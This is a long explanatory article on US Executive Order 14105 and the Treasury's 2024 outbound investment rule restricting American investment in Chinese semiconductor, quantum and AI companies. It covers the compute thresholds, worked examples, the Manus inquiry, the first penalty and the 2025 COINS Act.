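# Executive Order 14105 and the US Limits on Investment in Chinese AI, Chips and Quantum Computing

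## Why the White House restricted investment in Chinese technology, 2021 to August 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on August 9, 2023, to limit American investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum computing and artificial intelligence. The order directed the Treasury to write regulations that ban some of these investments and require Americans to report others. *Biden limits U.S. investments in Chinese A.I. and chip industry* (Boak, 2023) reported that the administration called the move targeted.

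Before Executive Order 14105, Washington had mostly left Americans free to invest in China. The main exception was President Trump's 2020 ban on Americans buying the securities of Chinese companies that the government had listed as tied to the military. President Biden kept that list, with changes, but his 2023 order applied to whole fields of technology, so it could reach companies the government had not identified. Few governments screened outbound investment at all. At the House Financial Services Committee's February 2023 hearing, *Combatting the Economic Threat from China*, former Treasury official Thomas Feddo could think of only two that did, Taiwan and South Korea.

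### What export controls and CFIUS left uncovered

The United States already had two ways to keep sensitive technology from a rival. The Commerce Department runs export controls on goods, software and technical information. It can require an American firm to get a licence before shipping a chipmaking machine to China, and can refuse to grant one. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews incoming foreign investment, such as a Chinese company's purchase of an American one.

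Export controls did not stop Americans from investing in Chinese companies that were developing restricted technology. Peter Harrell, who worked on international economics in Biden's White House, gave an example at the House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money into China's Military Might* (2024). Since October 2022, American companies had been barred from sending China the tools and designs for high-end chips. But an American venture capitalist could still put $20 million into a Chinese start-up trying to build the same tools, then help it recruit engineers and find customers, because the investor shipped no controlled technology.

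Some people doubted that a new programme was needed. Richard Ashooh, who had run export controls under Trump and by 2023 worked for the chip-equipment maker Lam Research, told the House Financial Services Committee that the export rules already defined "support" by Americans to include financing. He suggested that officials could build on that definition, but he wanted more study first.

Biden instead relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 statute behind most American sanctions. It lets a president regulate or block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but he must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Biden did so in the White House's *Executive Order 14105* (2023). He named China's progress in the three technologies as the threat and described American investment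 only as something that risks making it worse.

IEEPA spared the administration a vote in Congress, at a price in permanence. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and a later president can simply end it. Semafor's *China investment limits are dividing the Biden administration* found it surprising that a cause with so much support in both parties should rest on something so easy to undo. (Nobody has undone it so far: the White House continued the emergency in August 2025, on the same grounds.)

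### The argument in the order

Biden argued in the order that some American investments may speed up technology that China is developing to counter the United States and its allies. He reasoned that progress in chips, quantum computing and AI gives a country computing power that it can use to design weapons and break codes. He also said that China has removed the barriers between its civilian and military industries, so the armed forces can end up with what a private firm develops. American investors, in his view, help such firms succeed by providing more than money.

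Biden's order said that China was removing barriers between private firms and the military and diverting technology to military use, but it didn't explain how Beijing gets a reluctant company to share. Matthew Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, offered an explanation at the 2024 House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing. He cited China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations and citizens to assist the country's intelligence services, and the Communist Party cells that he said now make the decisions inside many well-known technology companies. If he is right, it makes little sense for an American investor to ask whether a Chinese AI firm is "commercial".

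The same reasoning led both Pottinger and Harrell to prefer rules for whole sectors over lists of named companies. Pottinger counted only 68 firms that Washington had put on its list of military-linked companies since late 2020, a tiny fraction of those he thought belonged there. Harrell cited SenseTime, a Chinese surveillance company that took American investment as early as 2017. The company already had the money and contacts by the time the US government understood, in 2019, that SenseTime was taking part in surveillance in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained Uyghurs on a large scale.

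The main argument for the restrictions was that investors bring companies more than money. In the order, Biden listed these intangible benefits as standing, management help, networks of investors and talent, and easier access to markets and further funding. Tarun Chhabra, then senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign-policy and defence staff, had made the same point in *Global China* (2022), a public conversation at Brookings, a Washington think tank. He called the problem "technology acceleration". Export controls deal with a particular design or device, he said, whereas an experienced investor knows how to scale up technology that already exists in China. The investor's presence also signals to other investors that the company is worth backing.

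The argument for restricting investment would be rather weak without the intangible benefits that accompany American money, because China isn't short of capital. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, made this point to Harrell and Pottinger. He said China earns about a third of a trillion dollars a year from its trade surplus with the United States, so a promising start-up that loses $20 million from an American investor will find the same amount in China. Sherman still wanted to stop deals that give Americans a reason to offer advice and introductions.

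The order contains no evidence on how much the know-how matters. Biden wrote cautiously that China is exploiting American investments or has "the ability to exploit" them, and that some "may accelerate" its progress. In *Outbound Investment Controls*, an interview with two policy analysts published within a week of the signing, Schneider and Hauser (2023) gave the most prominence to the question of how indispensable American venture capital was to these Chinese firms.

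### What anyone knew about the money

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the most detailed public figures on American investment in Chinese AI in February 2023. Its analysts searched Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding, for investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. They found 167 American investors in 401 deals, or 17 percent of the 2,299 deals in the data, according to the South China Morning Post's *US investors poured billions into Chinese AI firms*. The 401 deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, or 37 percent of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised.

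The $40.2 billion is the full value of every deal in which at least one American investor took part, including money from Chinese and other investors. CSET could not separate the shares, but the American contribution was less than 37 percent, possibly much less.

Calculated from CSET's totals, deals with an American investor averaged about $100 million, and deals without one about $37 million. American backing may have helped companies raise more, which would be consistent with Chhabra's remark about signals, or Americans may have picked companies that were going to raise a lot anyway. The totals are consistent with both explanations. CSET also found that 91 percent of the American deals came at the venture-capital stages, when a young company has most use for coaching and contacts, but a count of deals can't show whether investors passed on any expertise.

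The data also had problems. The first version of the study credited Qualcomm Ventures with 13 investments and Intel Capital with 11, and CSET revised the report later that month after Qualcomm sent it new information. Then in July the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, published an opinion piece, *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), which put the total for 2015 to 2023 at 760 deals by 243 American investors, worth $40.29 billion. That is nearly twice as many deals as CSET found, for almost exactly the same money, so the two organizations can't have been counting the same thing.

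Chhabra said at Brookings that the government lacked information it ought to have on these investments. CSET advised the government to collect data through a pilot programme and to understand the flows properly before restricting them. Chhabra agreed that the government needed reports from investors, but he also wanted it to act on what it learned, and he thought the concerns about chips were already clear enough.

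### The National Security Council and the Treasury

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, briefly mentioned outbound investment in a speech to a conference on emerging technology on July 13, 2021. He said the administration was looking at investment that "could circumvent the spirit of export controls" or otherwise strengthen competitors (Sullivan, 2021, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). In September 2022, he reported progress on an approach to investments that export controls would miss (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

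In a better-known passage of that second speech, Sullivan said the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He was talking about export controls, but two weeks later Chhabra agreed with his interviewer at Brookings that the plans to restrict investment had the same goal.

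Sullivan (2023) emphasized restraint in his April speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*. He described the policy as "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies and openness for the rest. He included the coming investment limits among "tailored measures" and rejected Beijing's charge of a technology blockade.

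The jobs and views of his staff are better documented than who drafted what. Harrell was senior director for international economics and competitiveness, a post shared between the NSC and the National Economic Council, from January 2021 through 2022. ChinaTalk's *Competition Policy 2025* says his White House work included export controls and investment restrictions. Chhabra spoke for the policy in public while colleagues were still settling its details. He said companies had told him they preferred clear red lines to case-by-case review, since a slow review can end a deal just as a ban would. He also said some firms strongly supported restrictions.

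Nearly everything known about the dispute inside the administration comes from unnamed people talking to reporters. In December 2022 Semafor reported that the White House had drafted a plan and the Treasury was pushing to narrow it. Paul Rosen, the assistant Treasury secretary for investment security, had been listening to worried executives in New York, Boston and elsewhere. Firms that had spoken with officials included BlackRock, KKR and the venture firm Sequoia. Sequoia's China arm had just raised a $9 billion fund, which according to Semafor had helped prompt the White House's concern.

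Axios' *Scoop* (2023) added that Sullivan had met cabinet secretaries in mid-December to work on the draft, and that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had asked for more time to discuss the implications with allies. Biotechnology and batteries looked likely to be dropped from the draft.

There is little evidence of the Commerce Department's position. *White House split delays plans for investment controls on China* quoted two industry officials who said that Commerce had joined the Treasury in resisting. They described an argument that European and Asian banks would keep the Chinese business that American firms had to give up. Both departments declined to comment, and a senior official called talk of an impasse "inaccurate".

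The most dramatic account came at the end of February, when Bade (2023) reported in Politico that five people on Capitol Hill and among lobbyists expected Biden to settle mainly for disclosure. He might ban investment in advanced chips, but AI and quantum deals would probably only have to be reported. Bade presented this as a Treasury victory over the NSC, and said the NSC's side had lost momentum when Harrell left. An NSC spokesperson said on the record that the premise was false.

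The order left out biotechnology and clean energy, as Axios and Bade had predicted. But Biden told the Treasury to write bans as well as reporting requirements, and he did not limit the bans to chips. Either the plan became stricter after February or Bade's sources were wrong. The description of Harrell as a departed hawk also fits poorly. Three weeks before Bade's article, he urged the House Financial Services Committee to support a "narrowly-targeted mechanism" for a small number of investments. He had left government by then and his views may have changed, but this suggests that the two sides were closer than they appeared in the headlines.

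Whatever part the NSC played in designing the policy, the order gives the national security adviser only one formal role, which is to receive the Treasury's reports on their way to the president. The Treasury must send these at least once a year, covering how well the measures work and what China has achieved. It also writes the rules in consultation with Commerce, investigates violations and grants exemptions.

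### The bills in Congress

The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes the order as a response to activity in Congress, where some members had been pursuing the issue since 2016. That is at least half of the explanation, but the executive branch had also taken an interest. Sullivan was already talking about outbound investment in July 2021, and Pottinger says Trump's officials were working on the same loophole in 2020.

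Senators Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, introduced the first big bill in 2021. Their National Critical Capabilities Defense Act would have created a federal panel, led by the US Trade Representative, that could review and refuse American investments across much of the Chinese economy. Its backers tried to attach it to the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and then to the annual defence bill, but failed both times, according to Bade. Chhabra remembered the CHIPS Act proposal as mainly a notification scheme, so the sponsors had presumably trimmed it by then.

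Critics usually complained that the bill was too broad. Clete Willems, a former Trump White House official, told the House Financial Services Committee that it was the kind of bureaucratic mechanism one expects from Beijing. But he also thought American companies shouldn't finance China's development of technology they couldn't legally export there.

In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add a much narrower measure, the Outbound Investment Transparency Act, to the defence bill. It required investors to notify the government but did not ban any investments. Sullivan had already told Semafor (*Congress is zeroing in on a bipartisan target*) that the administration supported efforts at greater transparency.

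The House was the obstacle to legislation limiting outbound investment. Patrick McHenry, the Republican chairman of its Financial Services Committee, wanted only sanctions on named companies. In Semafor's *House Republicans might try to stop Biden’s order on China investments*, he kept "all options on the table" against the president's plan, and he had suggested that appropriators refuse to fund it. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted rules by sector. CNAS (2024) found the House still divided along these lines in January 2024. By then the defence bill had passed without outbound limits, and McCaul told his committee that the provision "got pulled."

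### What Biden signed

The order covers three sectors: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and artificial intelligence. Its annex names one country of concern, the People's Republic of China, together with Hong Kong and Macau. The limits can also apply to a company based elsewhere if Chinese persons own it. The Treasury may add or remove technologies within the three sectors, but only the president can add a sector or country.

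Biden's order covers two kinds of transaction. A prohibited transaction involves technology that poses a "particularly acute" threat because it could significantly advance China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. A notifiable transaction involves technology that may contribute to the threat, and Americans may proceed with it but must report it to the Treasury. The Treasury can force an investor to sell a prohibited stake, refer suspected crimes to the attorney general, and exempt a deal in the national interest. To stop Americans from working through foreign companies, Biden authorised rules that make them responsible for the foreign firms they control and forbid them to knowingly direct a deal they could not make themselves.

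The order created no immediate duties for investors, as Bloomberg Law's *Tech Outbound Investment Is Target of National Security Scrutiny* pointed out. Biden left it to the Treasury to decide which chips and AI systems belonged in which tier, and the Treasury later based the dividing line for AI partly on computing power.

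## How the October 2024 rule works and where it drew the line for AI

On August 9, 2023, the day Biden signed the order, the Treasury published its first ideas for the rule in an advance notice, which asks for comments before a rule is drafted. The notice drew 60 letters, many from business associations, according to the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*. The Treasury issued a full draft on June 21, 2024, received more than 40 further letters, and issued the final rule on October 28. The rule applies to deals completed on or after January 2, 2025.

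### How training compute got into the rule

In the advance notice, the Treasury sorted AI by its use and, for reporting, focused on systems designed exclusively for certain non-military applications. One commenter later asked for a return to that wording. The Treasury refused in the preamble to the final rule because the wording would miss technology with both civilian and military uses.

The 2024 draft added a test of training compute, the total number of operations that a developer uses to train a model. Biden had used the same measure in his October 2023 executive order on AI safety. The Treasury had not settled on the numbers, so it offered a choice. The line for reporting a deal could be 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 operations, and the line for a ban could be 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26. (Each step up means ten times as much computing.)

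Several commenters wanted the ban's threshold set at 10^26 operations because it was the least restrictive option, was consistent with Biden's AI order and, they thought, was more likely to single out the dangerous systems. One of them pointed out that some widely available commercial models had already been trained with 10^25 operations. No commenter stated a preference among the three proposed reporting thresholds. The Treasury chose 10^25 for the ban and 10^23, the strictest proposed figure, for reporting.

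The Treasury Department wrote that 10^23 is at the lower end of the large models released so far, and that it chose the figure based on how many publicly known Chinese models would exceed it. It said the ban line captures "a number of models" from China with implications for national security. It didn't say how many or name any, so outsiders can't check whether the line was set in a sensible place.

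Commenters also worried that the rule would cover companies that only use AI. It defines an AI system as any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on AI, which could describe many ordinary products. The Treasury kept that definition almost word for word but narrowed what counts as developing a system. A company that builds on someone else's model counts as a developer only if its work involves design or substantive modification, such as removing the model's safeguards. Fine-tuning another firm's model for internal, non-commercial use doesn't count unless the use is military, intelligence, mass surveillance, digital forensics, penetration testing (trying to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses) or the control of robots.

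### Whom and which deals the rule covers

Investors have to apply the rule themselves. The Treasury Department's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024) states that the programme does not review investments case by case. An investor can ask for a national interest exemption, but otherwise works through the following questions independently.

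The rule applies to US persons, which means American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. An American parent company must also take "all reasonable steps" to stop the foreign companies it controls from making banned deals, and must report any notifiable deals they make. An American executive at a foreign fund may not approve a deal that the rule would ban a US person from making, but he can recuse himself from the decision and keep his job.

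A Chinese company is a "covered foreign person" if it does any of the chip, quantum or AI work that the rule lists. A company counts as Chinese if it is organised, headquartered or mainly run in China, Hong Kong or Macau. Wherever it is based, it also counts if Chinese persons together hold at least 50 percent of its votes, its board's voting power or its equity. A California start-up doing listed work can therefore be covered if a Chinese citizen without a green card owns half of it. The Treasury Department heard objections to this but kept the test, on the grounds that such an owner still has ties to China.

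A separate 50 percent test covers holding companies, such as a Cayman Islands company whose only business is a stake in a Beijing AI lab. Such a company is a covered foreign person if it has a seat on the lab's board, a stake in the lab or contractual control over it, and if more than 50 percent of the company's revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses comes from or runs through the lab. A company with several such holdings adds them together, leaving out any that account for less than $50,000 a year. A comparison of the two texts by the law firm WilmerHale (2024) shows that the June draft had no such minimum.

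Is the deal of a covered type? The rule applies to:

- buying shares, or an interest that can turn into shares
- converting such an interest into shares
- making a loan that carries an owner's rights, such as a share of profits or a board seat
- building or expanding operations in China that will do covered work
- entering a joint venture with a Chinese partner to do covered work
- putting money into a foreign fund that is likely to invest in Chinese companies in the three sectors, if the fund then does such a deal

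University research, technology licensing, ordinary bank lending and advice generally fall outside the rule. One commenter argued that the Treasury was really trying to regulate access to expertise and professional networks, and that IEEPA would not allow this. The Treasury answered that giving someone such access "is not a covered transaction". This is a little odd, given that the case for the order was mostly about what investors bring besides money. The rule stops Americans from buying stakes in certain Chinese labs, on the theory that help comes with the stake, but it doesn't stop them from helping those labs without investing.

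### The exceptions

The broadest exception is for publicly traded securities, on any exchange in any country. It also covers mutual funds and index funds registered in the United States. An investor loses the exception if they get rights, such as the right to nominate directors, that go beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders. The exception also doesn't cover a bank that buys shares before a company's stock market debut to resell them, because the company then gets both capital and help reaching the market.

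Another exception covers limited partners, who put money into a fund but don't run it. They may commit up to $2 million to a foreign fund, or any amount if the fund promises in a binding contract not to use their money for deals the rule covers. The Treasury's draft had proposed either a $1 million limit or a test based on the investor's share of the fund. Several commenters preferred the test and none preferred the dollar limit, but the Treasury chose the dollar limit and doubled it. It reasoned that a big American institution gives a Chinese company standing even when the institution is passive and its share of the fund is small.

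Binding commitments made to a fund before January 2, 2025 are also exempt, even if the fund calls for the money later. The draft rule had used the date of Biden's order as the cut-off, which commenters thought unfair. The exemption does not cover an investor who had signed a contract directly with a Chinese company but had not closed the deal by January 2. Other exceptions cover employees' stock options, full buyouts of Chinese owners, and money that an American parent sends a Chinese subsidiary to continue work it was already doing.

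Several commenters asked for a general exception for small stakes. The Treasury refused because an early-stage company may want a well-known backer as much as the cash.

### The lines for AI, chips and quantum computing

If no exception applies, whether the deal is prohibited or only notifiable depends on the target's work. For AI, the criteria are based on use and training compute, and meeting any one of them is enough.

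| Criterion | Banned | Notifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | The developer designed the system exclusively for this use, or intends this use | The developer designed the system for this use, but not exclusively |
| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | No ban on this ground | The developer intends this use |
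| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^23 operations |
| Training compute, for a system trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^24 operations | More than 10^23 operations |

Commenters complained that investors would struggle to tell "designed" from "exclusively designed". The Treasury Department suggested looking at the developer's funders, customers and training data. The notifiable group in the top row looks small in any case, because it covers companies that designed a system with military use in mind but don't intend it to be used that way.

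For chips, the rule bans investment in companies that make chip-design software, the main chipmaking machines, or supercomputers above a set capacity. It also bans investment in companies that design chips as powerful as those under export control, package chips with advanced techniques, or fabricate advanced chips, which for logic chips means a production process of 16/14 nanometres or less. Investment in all other chip design, fabrication and packaging is notifiable, however old the technology. Quantum computing has no notifiable tier. The rule bans investment in companies that develop quantum computers or make their critical components, and in some makers of quantum sensors and networks, depending on how the products are used.

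A notifiable deal can become a banned one if the company is on certain government blacklists. The most important is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. Americans cannot invest in a listed company that does any covered work, even packaging older types of chips.

### What the investor knew, and what happens afterwards

A deal is covered only if the investor knew the relevant facts at the time. An investor counts as knowing a fact if it was aware of a high probability that the fact was true, or if a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have turned it up. The Treasury considers what the investor asked, what contractual assurances it sought, whether it checked public and commercial databases, and whether it ignored warning signs such as evasive answers. An investor that made such an inquiry and still didn't find out has not broken the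 rule. If it learns the truth later, it has 30 days to report the deal, even if the rule would have banned it.

An investor must notify the Treasury Department of an ordinary notifiable deal within 30 days after completion. The investor describes the target, the price, the stake, the business reason for the deal and the target's work that brings the deal under the rule, and must keep the supporting papers for ten years. The Treasury may ask questions, or the investor may receive only an automatic receipt. The Treasury expected about 180 filers and 318 notices a year.

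When the rule came out, the maximum civil penalty was $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater. The fixed sum rises each year with inflation. On a $50 million investment, the maximum would be $100 million. The Treasury Department can also force the investor to sell a prohibited stake. It takes into account whether the investor voluntarily reported the violation.

### Three worked examples

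Suppose an American venture fund wants to pay $50 million for a small stake in DeepSeek, which released the language model DeepSeek-V3 a week before the rule took effect. The fund is a US person, DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops AI, and its shares don't trade on an exchange. No exception applies, so how the rule treats the investment depends on what DeepSeek has built.

Researchers commonly estimate the compute used to train a language model as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion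 tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is 33 times the reporting line and a third of the ban line. On compute alone, the fund may buy the stake and must report it within 30 days of completion. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be too low by a factor of three to change the result. (An investor who carelessly used all 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10^25 and conclude that the deal was illegal.)

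Investment in DeepSeek could still be banned if the company intended one of its systems for military use, had another model above 10^25, or were on the Entity List. When a developer transfers knowledge from one model to another, the Treasury Department counts the compute that went into both. Read literally, this means that a Chinese company could cross the threshold for a ban by training a tiny model on the answers of a huge American one, even though it had done almost none of the computing itself.

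Now suppose the fund prefers a Shenzhen start-up that makes warehouse robots and trained its control model with 10^20 operations, a thousandth of the reporting threshold. The fund must report this deal too, because the start-up intends the system to control robots. If the start-up intends to sell the system to the Chinese army for combat logistics, the rule bans the investment, regardless of how much computation was used to train the model. The same rules would apply to a surgical robot. Commenters asked for exemptions for medicine and cars, but the Treasury wanted to monitor technology that could have military uses.

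The third company designs proteins, and it trained a model with 2 × 10^24 operations, mostly on biological sequences. This is less compute than DeepSeek-V3 used, but the rule bars the fund from investing because the threshold for a ban on such models is 10^24. If the company had used the same amount of compute to train mainly on ordinary text, the fund would only have had to report the investment. One commenter had asked the Treasury to require only reporting for biological models, calling the relationship between training compute and biological risk inconclusive. The Treasury set the lower threshold for a ban without really answering that point.

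### Objections and the Treasury's replies

Critics doubted that the amount of computation used to train a system is a good measure of how dangerous it is. The Treasury Department replied that it had considered other measures and had chosen this one to be consistent with Biden's AI order. It promised to watch for better benchmarks. One commenter conceded that compute, despite its limitations, was easier to administer than the alternatives, which seems to be the best argument for it. An investor can do the DeepSeek calculation in a minute, without the weeks of argument that could go into deciding what a system was "designed" for.

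The thresholds were also bound to become outdated, as the Treasury itself expected. More ordinary commercial systems cross a fixed threshold as developers train larger models, while more efficient training allows increasingly capable systems to stay below it. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was among China's strongest models when the rule took effect, yet its training compute was well below the ban threshold. Under the rule, the Treasury is to reassess the thresholds periodically, and in October 2026 it proposed to drop them.

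Investors complained that the Chinese company holds much of the information they need and may not want to share it. They asked for protection if they relied on its answers in good faith. The Treasury refused because it wanted to judge each case on all the circumstances, though it agreed that the facts can be hard to establish and suggested getting contractual assurances. It also declined to consider only the information an investor already had, since that would reward investors for not asking questions. It would not publish a list of covered companies, which it said would be incomplete, would change constantly and would encourage companies to restructure to get off it.

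I think the Treasury has the stronger argument about wilful ignorance, but the compute test makes the investors' problem worse. DeepSeek published its parameter and token counts, but when a developer keeps them secret, an investor has little to rely on except the developer's word.

One commenter objected that the public-shares exception was too permissive and called on the government to close the "passive-index loophole", through which American savings flow into Chinese companies via index funds. The Treasury Department rejected that description and said it had made the exception deliberately, because someone who buys listed shares is unlikely to pass on any know-how. That follows from the order's reasoning. But the exception leaves a large gap for anyone who wants to deny these companies American money, whether or not know-how comes with it, and the older ban on the securities of listed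 military-linked companies closes only part of that gap.

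## The rule in force, the 2025 law and the 2026 proposal

The 2024 rule took effect on January 2, 2025, and Donald Trump returned to the presidency on January 20. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety that day but left the investment limits in place.

Trump sought to tighten the limits in the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum he issued that February. He directed the Treasury to consider extending them to biotechnology, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley. He raised the possibility of covering publicly traded shares, which the 2024 rule exempts. Trump also promised a faster review for investors from allied countries who want to buy into American companies, and the Treasury announced its plans for one in May 2025, as the law firm Proskauer described in *Treasury’s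 Latest Moves*. Biden's programme suited this policy because Trump wanted to attract allied investment while keeping American money out of Chinese technology.

Trump also renewed Biden's national emergency in August 2025. The rule still depended on it, because Congress had not yet passed a law on the subject.

### Benchmark and Manus

The rule's first public test came in the spring of 2025. Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, had launched Manus that March. Manus is an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports by itself. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm and early backer of eBay, Twitter and Uber, led a $75 million investment in the company and did not notify the Treasury.

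Some of Benchmark's rivals were furious about the deal. Delian Asparouhov of the venture firm Founders Fund compared it to funding Russia's space programme in 1972, according to Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark’s Manus Deal Sparks Backlash Over Chinese AI* (2025), and Republican senators said Benchmark was in effect aiding the Chinese government. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported on May 9 that the Treasury had sent Benchmark an inquiry asking whether the rule covered the investment and, if not, why not.

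Several law firms had told Benchmark that the rule did not apply. They reasoned that Butterfly Effect was not developing AI because Manus was a "wrapper", a product that runs on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's models. They also concluded that the company wasn't Chinese because it was incorporated in the Cayman Islands, had staff in the United States, Singapore and Japan as well as China, and kept its data outside China on servers run by Western companies.

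Semafor reported that Manus fine-tuned some of the models it used, which weakens the argument that it was only a wrapper around existing models. The rule's allowance for fine-tuning didn't apply because Manus was a commercial product.

Even so, a developer falls outside the rule unless its system meets one of the criteria for use or training compute. A general-purpose assistant isn't designed for armies or robots, which leaves compute. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, one of its larger open models at the time, has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate gives:

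6 × (72 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 8 × 10^24 operations

That is far above the reporting threshold and slightly below the threshold for a ban. If Manus had fine-tuned a model of this size, and the Treasury counted Alibaba's training as well as Manus's own, Benchmark should have reported the deal. If the Treasury counted only the fine-tuning, Benchmark was almost certainly right not to report it.

The argument based on Butterfly Effect's incorporation in the Cayman Islands looks weaker, because under the rule's test for holding companies, deciding whether the rule applied would also require the company's accounts.

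In mid-2025 the company closed most of its Chinese operations, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes re-incorporation there as a way to bypass the American restrictions. The research firm Rhodium Group, in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), thought the move had made it hard for the Treasury to justify its review. But the Treasury sent its inquiry before the move, and the move could not change the company's status at the time Benchmark invested.

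The outcome of the inquiry is not public. The Treasury announced its first penalty in October 2026, against a different investor, so Benchmark had evidently not paid one by then.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Manus on December 29, 2025, for about $2 billion. The 2024 rule probably did not prevent the purchase, because it makes an exception for full buyouts of Chinese owners. But on April 27, 2026, China's main economic planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). In June, the early investors HSG (formerly Sequoia's China arm), ZhenFund and Tencent were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering restructuring as a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy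 back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

Manus announced its return to independence in August. According to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, Butterfly Effect said on October 8 that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent also took part. Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026) gives the reported valuation as $4 billion.

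### The first penalty

Amidi LLC is the parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in and coaches start-ups. On April 19, 2025, a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a private Shanghai company. Noematrix develops "embodied AI", software that lets robots make sense of their surroundings and do physical work.

The investment was legal, but Amidi, as the fund's American parent, had until May 19 to report it to the Treasury and never did. The Treasury fined Amidi $200,000 in July 2026, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026), and announced the fine on October 7. Officials found the deal through regular market monitoring, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026).

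In its announcement, the Treasury did not say which criterion made the deal notifiable. The most likely one is the control of robots. Noematrix might also have trained a model above the compute threshold, but nothing in the public account of the case suggests that it did.

Twice the value of this deal was only $184,956, so the legal maximum was the rule's fixed sum, $368,136 before adjustments for inflation. Amidi paid $200,000, a little over half the maximum and more than twice what its fund had invested. The Taiwanese journalist 方 (2026) reported in *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰* that the Treasury had not explained how it arrived at that amount.

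This small case concerned missing paperwork, so it is weak evidence of how the Treasury would treat a large banned investment. Still, the Treasury penalised an American company over a five-figure purchase by its Chinese subsidiary, which should worry any firm that assumed a deal could be too small or too distant to be penalised.

### About a hundred notices

The Treasury received about 100 notifications in roughly the programme's first 21 months, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). They concerned chips and AI, and came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs. The Treasury did not break down the total by investor type or give the value of the deals.

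The Treasury estimated in 2024 that it would receive 318 notices a year, or roughly 560 over the same period, but it received less than a fifth of that. Americans may have made fewer of these investments than officials expected, or the estimate may have been poor. Some investors must also have failed to report, as Amidi did. The Treasury wrote that it has been watching deals that were "either potentially prohibited or not notified", but it did not say how many, so the low count can't show whether the rule discouraged investment or investors ignored it.

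### What Congress changed in December 2025

Congress had nearly passed similar limits a year earlier, in December 2024, when its leaders put them into a stopgap spending bill. That bill collapsed after President-elect Trump and Elon Musk attacked it, and the shorter bill that replaced it left the limits out. Rival proposals followed in 2025, including the Senate's FIGHT China Act, before lawmakers agreed on the COINS Act, according to WireScreen's *The COINS Act and the New Era of Outbound Investment Controls*. By then McHenry, the main opponent of rules for whole sectors, had retired from the House.

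Trump signed the COINS Act on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defence bill. It adds a new title to the Defense Production Act of 1950, so the programme no longer has to rest on IEEPA and a yearly declaration of emergency. A future president who wants to end the programme will need Congress to repeal the law, although the Treasury still has considerable freedom to decide how strict the rules are. The law authorises $150 million to carry it out, according to Mondaq's *2026 NDAA Updates to Outbound Investment Rule*, and reportedly runs for seven years.

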